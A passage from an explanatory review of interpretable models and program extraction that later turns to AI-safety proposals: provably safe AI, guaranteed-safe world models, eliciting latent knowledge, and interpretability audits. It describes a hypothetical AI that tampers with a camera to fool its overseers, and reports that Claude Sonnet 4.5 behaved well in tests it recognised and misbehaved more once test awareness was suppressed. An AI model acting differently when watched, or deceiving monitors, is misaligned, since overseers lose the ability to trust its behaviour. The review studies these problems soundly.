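share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of a rule. With λ = 0.01, a fourth rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of the cases. Trying every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, but CORELS uses mathematical theorems to rule out large groups of lists at once. It found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute and proved that no better one exists.

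If such a proof shows that a short list is the best possible and the list still predicts badly, short lists are inadequate for the task, at least with the available inputs. A heuristic search may do badly because it missed a better model. Rudin says that CART and C4.5, which choose one test at a time, may use 200 conditions where five would do. VIPER relies on CART, so some of its trees may be larger than necessary.

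### The orbit of Mars

A search for an equation can also start from the data alone. In *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023), Khoo, Yang and colleagues tried this on the data behind Kepler's discovery that Mars moves in an ellipse. They used AI Feynman, a symbolic regression program from 2020 that had recovered 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*.

AI Feynman tries to split a problem repeatedly into smaller pieces, then searches for a formula for each piece. It trains a neural network on the data and uses the network to test for properties that simplify the problem. For example, if adding the same amount to two inputs never changes the output, the formula depends on those inputs only through their difference, so the search can replace the two variables with one. The network helps with the search, but the formula is meant to describe the data rather than the network.

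The data were 180 positions of Mars from the Rudolphine Tables, which Kepler published in 1627. Each position is given as an angle θ around the Sun and a distance r. An ellipse has the form r = p / (1 + ε cos θ), where p sets its size and the eccentricity ε measures how elongated it is. Khoo and colleagues ran the program with and without each of two kinds of help. One was to supply the sine and cosine of the angle instead of the angle itself. The other was to exclude exponentials and logarithms, which make no sense for quantities with physical units.

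| Input | Functions | Time | Ellipse found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | All | 748 s | No |
| Angle | Restricted | 621 s | No |
| Sine and cosine | All | 1,451 s | Yes |
| Sine and cosine | Restricted | 1,184 s | Yes |

In the last run, three of the nine listed formulas had the right form. One of them was

r = 1 / (0.6624 − 0.0613 cos θ)

which implies an eccentricity of 0.0925, close to the modern value of 0.0934. The minus sign only means that the tables measure the angle from the point where Mars is farthest from the Sun. The formula with the best fit raised the same expression to the power −1.0013 instead of −1, so a person still had to recognise the small difference as an artefact.

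With the raw angle, the program's best formula was a cubic polynomial. It fits the half-orbit in the tables quite well, but a polynomial doesn't repeat with each orbit. After a full revolution, Mars is back at its starting distance of 1.67 AU from the Sun, while the polynomial with the published coefficients gives about 3 AU.

A direct search can find this law in 20 minutes without a teacher network if someone supplies the right variables. Kepler had also already converted sightings from a moving Earth into positions around the Sun, which was much of the work.

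Khoo, Rajiv and colleagues (2023), in a second paper titled *Celestial Machine Learning*, tried to have AI Feynman do this step as well. They converted computed positions of Mars and the Sun, as seen from Earth in 1601 and 1602, to coordinates centred on the Earth, on Mars and on the Sun. They then used AI Feynman to look for a formula for the distance between Mars and the Sun in each coordinate system. Seven of the nine best formulas used coordinates centred on the Sun, and they interpret this as a discovery that Mars orbits the Sun.

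This interpretation is doubtful. In coordinates centred on the Sun, Pythagoras's theorem gives an object's distance from the Sun whatever its orbit. One of the seven formulas was √(x² + 1.178y²), which is Pythagoras's theorem with the third coordinate expressed in terms of y. None of the seven was the equation of the orbit. AI Feynman found the ellipse only after the researchers had chosen the Sun as the centre and flattened the orbit into a plane. The eccentricity was then about 7% too high in one version and 11% too low in another.

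### Networks made of readable functions

Because gradient descent is fast, some researchers use it to train networks that they can rewrite as formulas. Equation-learner networks, including SymbolNet, use readable functions such as squares and sines as their units. Writing out the formula loses no fidelity because it is the same function as the finished network.

In *Integration of Neural Network-Based Symbolic Regression in Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery*, Kim, Lu and colleagues (2019) tested how often such networks find a known formula. They trained each network 20 times from different starting weights and compared two penalties that push weights to zero. One penalizes the square roots of the weights, and the other approximates a count of the non-zero weights.

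| Formula | Found with square-root penalty | Found with count penalty |
|---|---|---|
| xy | 80% | 100% |
| x² | 60% | 75% |
| x³ | 30% | 5% |
| x² + sin(2πy) | 20% | 80% |
| (xy + z) / 2 | 5% | 95% |
| exp(−x²) | 5% | 15% |

Training often ends in a local minimum, where no small change to the weights improves the fit, even though a very different formula would fit better. Local minima matter little for ordinary networks, where they tend to be almost as good as the best solution. Kim and colleagues consider one success in 20 runs enough, and a run takes less than a minute. To pick the right formula, they trained on inputs between −1 and 1 and compared the formulas' errors on inputs between −2 and 2, where the correct formula was usually better by orders of magnitude. This requires some data from outside the training range.

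Kim and colleagues concede that their method does not make the search for formulas fundamentally faster, but it lets a formula train together with an ordinary network. They demonstrated this on the task of adding two handwritten digits. An ordinary image network turned each picture into a single number, an equation-learner network combined the two numbers, and the only feedback was the correct sum. Training included only sums below 15. The table compares this system's share of correct answers on pictures from the training collection with that of a system that had an ordinary network in place of the equation learner.

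| | Sums below 15 | Sums of 15 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Equation learner | 92% | 87% |
| Ordinary network | 93% | 0.8% |

Kim and colleagues built one system with an equation learner and another with an ordinary network, a standard design with two layers of 50 units. The equation learner's formula is a weighted sum of the two numbers. Its system was one percentage point less accurate on familiar sums, but it succeeded on larger sums where the ordinary network failed. The image network, which does the harder part of the task, is still unreadable.

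Tsoi and colleagues originally trained SymbolNet directly on labelled data, although Bollhalder and colleagues used it for extraction. In one task, it was trained to identify, from 16 measurements, which of five kinds of particle had produced a jet. A set of five formulas with an average complexity of 16 was right 71% of the time. The simplest has the form 0.43 exp(−6.9c²), where c is a single measured property of the jet.

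Tsoi and colleagues also set up the methods they compared with their own. They gave PySR only half of the 16 inputs, because genetic searches become slow and less effective beyond about ten. They left PySR out of the comparison on images with 784 inputs, because formulas using fewer than ten pixels would have been inaccurate and using more would have made the search impractical.

SymbolNet can therefore train a readable model directly from labels or extract one from a network's outputs. In the search for unusual collisions, physicists had no examples of the particles they were looking for, so they used the teacher network's scores as the target instead of labels. Rudin's argument assumes that a target is available without the network.

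Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, introduced in 2024, have an adjustable curve on every connection, and their units only add up their inputs. After training, researchers remove unimportant connections and try to replace each remaining curve with a known function. The formula exp(sin(πx) + y²), for instance, needs just three curves: a sine, a square, and an exponential applied to their sum. In knot theory, a small network of this kind recovered relations that researchers had previously found with a much larger ordinary network.

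Transformer Programs (2023) apply a similar restriction to transformers. Each attention head reads only certain named variables and writes its result to a new one, and every variable takes its value from a fixed set. The choices are continuous during training so that gradient descent can work. They are then made discrete, and the network translates directly into Python. These transformers learned small tasks such as sorting short lists, but accuracy fell as the lists got longer.

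### Policies without a teacher

A tree policy is hard to train by gradient descent because moving a threshold slightly usually leaves every action unchanged, so the gradient doesn't show which way to move it. SYMPOL (2024) uses ordinary yes-or-no tests when the policy acts but treats them as gradual when computing gradients. The policy is therefore a readable tree throughout training, and there is no extraction step that could lose reward. In the reported experiments, these trees earned more reward on several control tasks than trees extracted from neural policies.

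Programs with loops are harder still, because changing one word can completely change what a program does. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes LEAPS, which arranges programs in a continuous space and then searches that space. They used Karel, a grid world where an agent has five actions and can detect walls and markers.

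1. Generate 50,000 random programs of up to 44 words, such as `if`, `while` and `move`, and set 35,000 of them aside for training.
2. Train one network to turn each program into a point on the map and another to turn points back into programs. Arrange the map so that programs with similar behaviour lie close together, even if their text differs. For example, "repeat twice: move" should be close to "move, move".
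3. For a new task, pick a batch of points, turn them into programs, run the programs and record their rewards.
4. Pick the next batch from around the best points, and repeat until the search converges or reaches a limit.

Steps 1 and 2 use no information about the task, so the same map can be used for many tasks. LEAPS needs networks, but none of them has learned to solve the task, so it has no teacher. Unlike the search for driving programs, it doesn't need a sketch for each task, but a person still has to design the language.

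Trivedi and colleagues report that LEAPS outperformed neural policies and other methods of writing programs, that its programs worked on larger grids, and that people could improve the programs by editing them. The comparison on larger grids requires caution because Rajabpour and colleagues traced much of the programs' advantage in Karel to their local view of the grid.

### World models written by language models

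WorldCoder (2024) uses a language model to write a world model in Python. An agent acts in its environment and records what happens, and the language model writes code that predicts the next state and the reward. If the code contradicts a recorded observation, the language model has to revise it. The code must also predict that some plan will reach a reward, which encourages the agent to try that plan and find out whether the code is right. In simple grid worlds, including a box-pushing puzzle, the agent needed far fewer interactions with its environment than conventional reinforcement learning.

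A single program becomes hard to write when many objects move at once or behave partly at random, so PoE-World (2025) has the language model write many small programs, each covering one regularity, such as how a ball bounces. It gives each program an adjustable weight and multiplies their predicted probabilities, so a future is likely only if the programs with high weights assign it a high probability. PoE-World built models of the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge from short demonstrations. Like the tree policies for Pong, these models received lists of objects rather than images.

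The small programs are readable individually, but their combined prediction may not be. If 20 programs apply to the same object, a reader has to weigh all 20 to predict where the object will go.

### Networks designed for later reading

Some researchers train a network but design it so that its parts will be easy to extract. The bottlenecks and L1 penalties in graph networks are an early example of this middle route. Seabourne and Cicirello (2026), in *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems*, do it for machines with friction. For a simple pendulum, their equation of motion is

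inertia × acceleration = applied torque − slope of the potential energy − damping × velocity

The network computes the inertia, the potential energy and the damping separately, and its design keeps inertia and damping positive. Friction can therefore only remove energy, and the modelled machine can't speed up by itself.

The design also prevents one term from representing a force that belongs in another. Earlier networks represented friction with an unrestricted extra force. Half of gravity could end up in the potential energy and the other half in the "friction" term, and the network would still predict every movement correctly. Here the damping term is zero when the pendulum is at rest, so the full force on a resting pendulum has to come from the potential energy.

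Recordings of a freely swinging pendulum determine only the ratios between its inertia, potential energy and damping, because doubling all three leaves the acceleration unchanged. With known motor torques, the recordings also determine the absolute values.

Seabourne and Cicirello tested the design on recordings of a real double pendulum, which moves chaotically, and on a six-joint industrial robot. They report that it predicted better than earlier networks based on the same branch of mechanics and was competitive with an unrestricted network. The advantage on unfamiliar states was largest with little training data. The design cannot represent friction that depends on past motion, such as the extra force needed to start moving a joint that has been at rest.

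For the robot, they then used SINDy to extract formulas. SINDy fits a weighted sum of terms from a prepared list and discards terms that contribute little. They report that the formulas stayed accurate and took less time to compute. Since the three parts are separate, an engineer can replace some with formulas and leave the others as networks.

Language models have no such physics to build in. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI instead trained small transformers on computer code while forcing nearly all weights to zero. They then removed every part that a given task did not need. One task was to end quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The remaining parts were few enough to follow step by step. Some detected the opening mark and whether it was single or double, and an attention head carried this information to the end of the text.

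At a fixed size, transformers with fewer non-zero weights were less capable, and a sparse transformer needed far more computing power than an ordinary one of equal capability. Larger sparse transformers offered a better compromise between capability and readability, but they were still tiny compared with models in use. Researchers could read only the parts of a model that handled narrow tasks.

### Extraction and direct training on the same task

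Few studies have tried both routes on one task. The comparisons below come from three studies that proposed an extraction method.

| Task | With extraction | Without a network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/r² force between simulated bodies | Right dependence on distance | Formula with a poor fit |
| Car racing, easier track | 1:02 per lap | 2:07 per lap |
| Car racing, Aalborg | 2:39 per lap | No program in 12 hours |
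| Recognising protein-coding DNA | Tree with 10 inner nodes | Tree with 155 inner nodes |

In all four rows, the team that designed the extraction method also set up the method it was compared with. For the force law, a fairer comparison would give the competing search displacements and distances, as the searches on the network's parts had, and have it look for a single pairwise formula to sum over all pairs. For DNA, the comparison was with C4.5, one of the programs that Rudin criticises for producing needlessly large trees, and the extracted trees could combine several conditions in a single test.

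The SYMPOL paper, which proposes a direct method, compared the two routes and found that the direct method did better. Fishell and colleagues' results for finite-state machines also favour direct learning, because their state-space models needed a lot of data and extracting a machine from one would have been needlessly indirect. These results don't show that either route is better in general.

These results suggest when a network helps the search. CORELS and AI Feynman succeeded on problems with a few meaningful inputs. The search for racing programs had 29 sensors to choose from and depended on the network's actions as a target. Networks can also help in ways other than as a teacher. AI Feynman uses one to split the problem, and LEAPS uses several to arrange the programs.

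A direct search can use only the available measurements. These were enough for Mars, because 180 accurate positions determine an ellipse very well. Extraction first needs enough data to train a network, which can then label more inputs, though those labels include the network's errors.

### What readability costs in performance

The measured losses vary widely between tasks on both routes.

| Readable model | Route | Compared with | Result |
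|---|---|---|---|
| Three rules for predicting arrests | Direct | COMPAS | Similar error rates |
| Formula for adding digits | Direct | Ordinary network | 1 point worse on familiar sums, 86 points better on larger ones |
| Formula for dark-matter halos | Extracted | Teacher network | Error 28% higher on familiar halos, 37% lower on dense ones |
| Tree for Swimmer | Extracted | Teacher network | Same reward |
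| Tree for HalfCheetah | Extracted | Teacher network | 44% less reward |

The task seems to matter more than whether a readable model is extracted from a network or trained directly. When a few meaningful inputs determine the answer, readable models lose little performance and may do better on unfamiliar inputs. They lose a lot when the answer depends on many inputs at once, as with HalfCheetah. Measuring the effect of the method alone would require comparing an extracted and a directly trained model of the same size on the same task, each tuned with equal effort. Among these studies, the racing comparison comes closest.

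Rudin's advice has a clear advantage when people only need a good model for a decision. The model they read is the one that makes the decision, so they don't have to check whether a separate explanation matches it. She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally good readable model exists. A weaker version of her proposal would require companies to report how well readable models perform on the same task, which would at least produce the comparisons that are missing here.

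Training a readable model directly cannot show what an existing network has learned. The three rules for predicting arrests perform about as well as COMPAS, but nobody could use them to find out whether COMPAS depends on race. Similarly, a separate program that does one of an existing language model's tasks equally well shows that the task has a readable solution, but the language model may solve it in another way.

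## Proposals to audit or deploy the extracted program in place of the network

People can audit a network by reading the program extracted from it to find out what the network has learned or how it will behave, while keeping the network in service. They can also discard the network and run the program instead. A mismatch between the program and the network has different consequences for each use.

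| Mismatch | Audit | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The network has a dangerous behaviour that the program lacks | The audit misses the danger | The danger goes away with the network |
| The program has a fault that the network lacks | A false alarm, which a test run of the network can expose | The fault goes into service unless somebody finds it |
| The program performs worse than the network | Little harm | Users get the worse performance |

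A program used to audit the network must match it closely on the inputs where the network misbehaves, and random tests may never reach those inputs. If the program is instead deployed in place of the network, it doesn't have to match the network at all, as long as it is safe and does the task well enough.

The collision probability that Farooq and Iqbal calculated for their trees gave no useful bound for the networks. If the trees flew the drones instead, the probability would apply directly, at least in the simulation and within the error of the calculation. But performance would suffer, because the trees captured all three targets in time less often than required.

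### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of work, by replacing the trained network with a program extracted from it.

1. Train a neural network on a task, so that it discovers the necessary algorithms and knowledge.
2. Write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. People remain in charge of this step, and AI helps them find gaps.
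3. Extract the network's algorithms and knowledge as ordinary code.
4. Have an AI system find a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification.
5. Check the proof with a simple program written by people, and deploy only the code.

Tegmark and Omohundro also want hardware that won't run code without a valid proof that it meets its specification. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and a checker can be as short as 300 lines of Python, so people need to understand only the checker and the specification. The extracted code has to be machine-checkable, but it doesn't have to be readable.

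They justify discarding the network by saying that "the black box helps for learning, not for execution". A network learns well because training can improve its weights gradually, whereas a search over programs has to try separate alternatives. The network has this advantage only during training, so they expect code that replicates what it does to perform just as well. That is reasonable for a complete replica, but many of the programs and trees extracted from policies performed worse than their teacher networks.

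Tegmark and Omohundro describe two ways to carry out step 3. An AI system could write down what it knows as code, much as physicists write down how objects fall. They worry that this may require AGI, in which case it would come too late to make AGI safe. Alternatively, a second AI system could study the first one's weights and activations. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) presented the binary adder that MIPS extracted from a recurrent network as a toy example of the whole procedure.

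Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof can guarantee safety. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. Because a computer has finitely many states, they conclude that a safety property with no proof can be violated. This is correct in principle, but the shortest proof may be far too long for anyone to find or store, so the lack of a known proof is not evidence of a flaw.

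### Verified code from a specification

In a later talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) calls the production of verified software "vericoding". A person writes the specification, and an AI system writes the code and the proof. He reports success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, three languages with verification tools. On the easier task of proving that existing code meets its specification, the rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

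These results suggest that automatic proof is becoming practical, but they provide little evidence about extraction, because the AI system starts from a specification and not from a trained network. Tegmark conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can express as code. Cats can't write any code, people can write down a modest part of what they know, and a superintelligent system might write down much more. He gives no measurements to support the conjecture.

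Even if the conjecture is true, it helps more with replacing the network than with auditing it. A proof checker rejects code that has no valid proof, regardless of what the system that wrote the code left out. In an audit, the omissions are the problem, and a proof that the code meets a specification cannot show that it contains everything the network has learned.

### World models that people can inspect

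*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, describes a broader family of approaches. A guaranteed-safe system has a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the actions are acceptable according to the world model. People inspect the world model rather than the network that proposes the actions, so the network can stay in use even if it is unreadable.

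Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. The main options are, from weakest to strongest:

- a trained simulator that nobody can read
- a learned generator of cause-and-effect models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough weight to established scientific models
- cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited
- models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics.

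Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers. For more complicated domains, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write them as probabilistic programs, an approach similar to WorldCoder and PoE-World. Another option is to learn a range of possible theories from data, favouring those that software can translate into ordinary language and back with little error.

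They also consider extracting a readable policy and proving it safe without a separate world model. They suspect that this will often be harder, because a policy can be more complex than the world it acts in. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. But a policy can also be simpler than its world. In one version of cart-pole, a tree with a single test balances the pole, and it is simpler than the equations for the pole's motion. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that which approach is easier depends on the domain and has to be learned from experience.

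### Proofs about an imperfect model of the world

The most obvious objection to all these proposals is that a proof about a model of the world may not hold in the world itself. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a policy is provably safe for n steps in the model, then the probability that it is safe in reality is at least

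(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.0001, this is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. Guarantees over many steps therefore need extremely accurate models. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying a system for a limited period and shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode if nobody can verify it again. They also recommend monitoring the world model's predictions during operation and having a backup system ready in case the predictions fail.

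People are especially hard to model. The proposed solution is to specify a set of things a person might do and prove that the system is safe for each of them. This avoids having to predict what the person will do, but if the set is large enough to be realistic, the system may have few useful actions that are safe in every case.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system could reliably carry out complicated harmful plans only if sufficiently accurate world models were possible. This is plausible, but such a system's world model might be as unreadable as the rest of its network. They reply more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

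The specification can also be wrong. "Never give harmful advice" is harder to specify than addition, and a measurable substitute for harm may work in normal situations but fail once a capable system optimises for it. Tegmark and Omohundro propose starting with properties that are easy to state, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. Proofs of these properties would be valuable, but they would not show that extraction works, because login software is already ordinary code.

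Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss requiring that an AI never give advice it believes to be harmful. To verify this, someone has to find the AI's beliefs inside the network, and even a complete extraction might not be enough to find them.

### Programs whose variables have no names

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some videos look good only because the actions tamper with the camera or leave a fake diamond behind.

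Suppose researchers extract the predictor perfectly and get this invented program:

```
p = 1
q = 0
for action in plan:
    if action == 3: p = 0
    if action == 7: q = 1
camera_shows_diamond = (p == 1 or q == 1)
```

After actions 3 and 7, p is 0, q is 1 and the camera shows a diamond. If p means that the diamond is in the vault and q means that the camera is replaying an old recording, the diamond is gone. If the meanings are swapped, the diamond is safe. The program is short and exactly faithful, but people can't tell from it which interpretation is correct. In a case this simple, they could find out what the actions do, but Christiano and colleagues are concerned with plans too complicated for people to follow.

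To interpret such a program, people need a way to translate its variables into their own concepts. Christiano and colleagues give an easy example. A person thinks of the diamond as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack", while the predictor has a variable for every point in space that records what is there. To translate, people can search for the points that contain the diamond and check whether they are in the vault or the pack. If the predictor's variables correspond to nothing familiar, people may have no idea how to translate them.

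Training a second component to do the translation raises the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because a component that reports what a person would believe after watching the video can do as well in training as one that translates correctly. Christiano and colleagues point out that the two components' reports differ only when tampering is good enough to fool people. Naming p and q by hand has the same weakness if people rely only on cases they can check.

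Christiano and colleagues look for worst cases. They find it plausible that training would produce the correct translator, so their argument shows that naming can fail but not how often. The extractions from physics largely avoided this problem because researchers had supplied the variables, but the formulas for Qwen's layers did not.

Replacing the network with the extracted program raises the same problem. To prove that the diamond stays in the vault, someone has to specify which variable in the world model represents the diamond being there. If they choose the variable for the camera recording, the proof can be valid even though the diamond is gone. Translating the model into ordinary language and back might not reveal the mistake, because software that always translates a variable q as "the diamond is in the vault" and that phrase back into q will recover q even if q represents the camera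 recording.

### Full reverse engineering as a goal

These proposals also assume that the program can be extracted, but researchers have done this only for small networks or narrow parts of larger ones. Michaud and colleagues call MIPS a "modest first step". Tegmark and Omohundro consider language models far too messy for easy formal verification, which is why they want to convert them into code. In his 2023 talk, Tegmark suggested that most of a large language model's parameters store facts. He suggested that people could therefore separate out the much smaller algorithmic part and prove things about it, but he did not explain how to separate the two.

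By the end of 2025, some leading interpretability researchers had given up full reverse engineering as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, says that progress had been disappointing and that near-complete reverse engineering still seems far out of reach. The obstacles include superposition and self-repair, in which other parts of a network may compensate when researchers disable one part, hiding what that part did. Methods that split activations into readable features also leave a substantial error that shows no sign of disappearing. The team still considers full reverse engineering one of several approaches worth trying, but now prefers problems where it can measure success on current models.

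Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, says Nanda hopes to identify 90% of the concepts a model uses 90% of the time, and to fill the gaps with other methods. That would make many audits more informative, but the unidentified concepts could easily include those behind a rare dangerous behaviour.

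The DeepMind team's main example is an audit that worked without an extracted program. Anthropic's tests of its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When researchers at Anthropic found a direction in its activations associated with being tested and subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The result was useful, but the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of the tests, so 8% is not a reliable estimate of how often it misbehaves outside them.

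*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal statement by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. It argues that behaviour alone may not reveal whether a model is scheming, and that safety methods are more likely to keep working on future models if people know why they work. It also cites progress. A 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour in a language model involved more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. In OpenAI's sparse transformers, about half a dozen channels and neurons explain behaviours of similar complexity. But OpenAI trained these new networks to be readable, so the comparison doesn't show that an existing network would be as easy to explain. The statement concedes that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding and that full understanding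 may be impossible.

A commenter on the post pointed out that people can't be certain of the answer to even one question about a network until they rule out hidden structure anywhere in it that would change the answer. This is a problem for audits, because a readable program for one part of the network doesn't show what the rest might do.

ARC released its AlgZoo models in January 2026 in response to this debate. It expects that ARC's networks with a few hundred parameters will probably have to become easy for researchers to understand before anyone can fully understand language models with billions of parameters.
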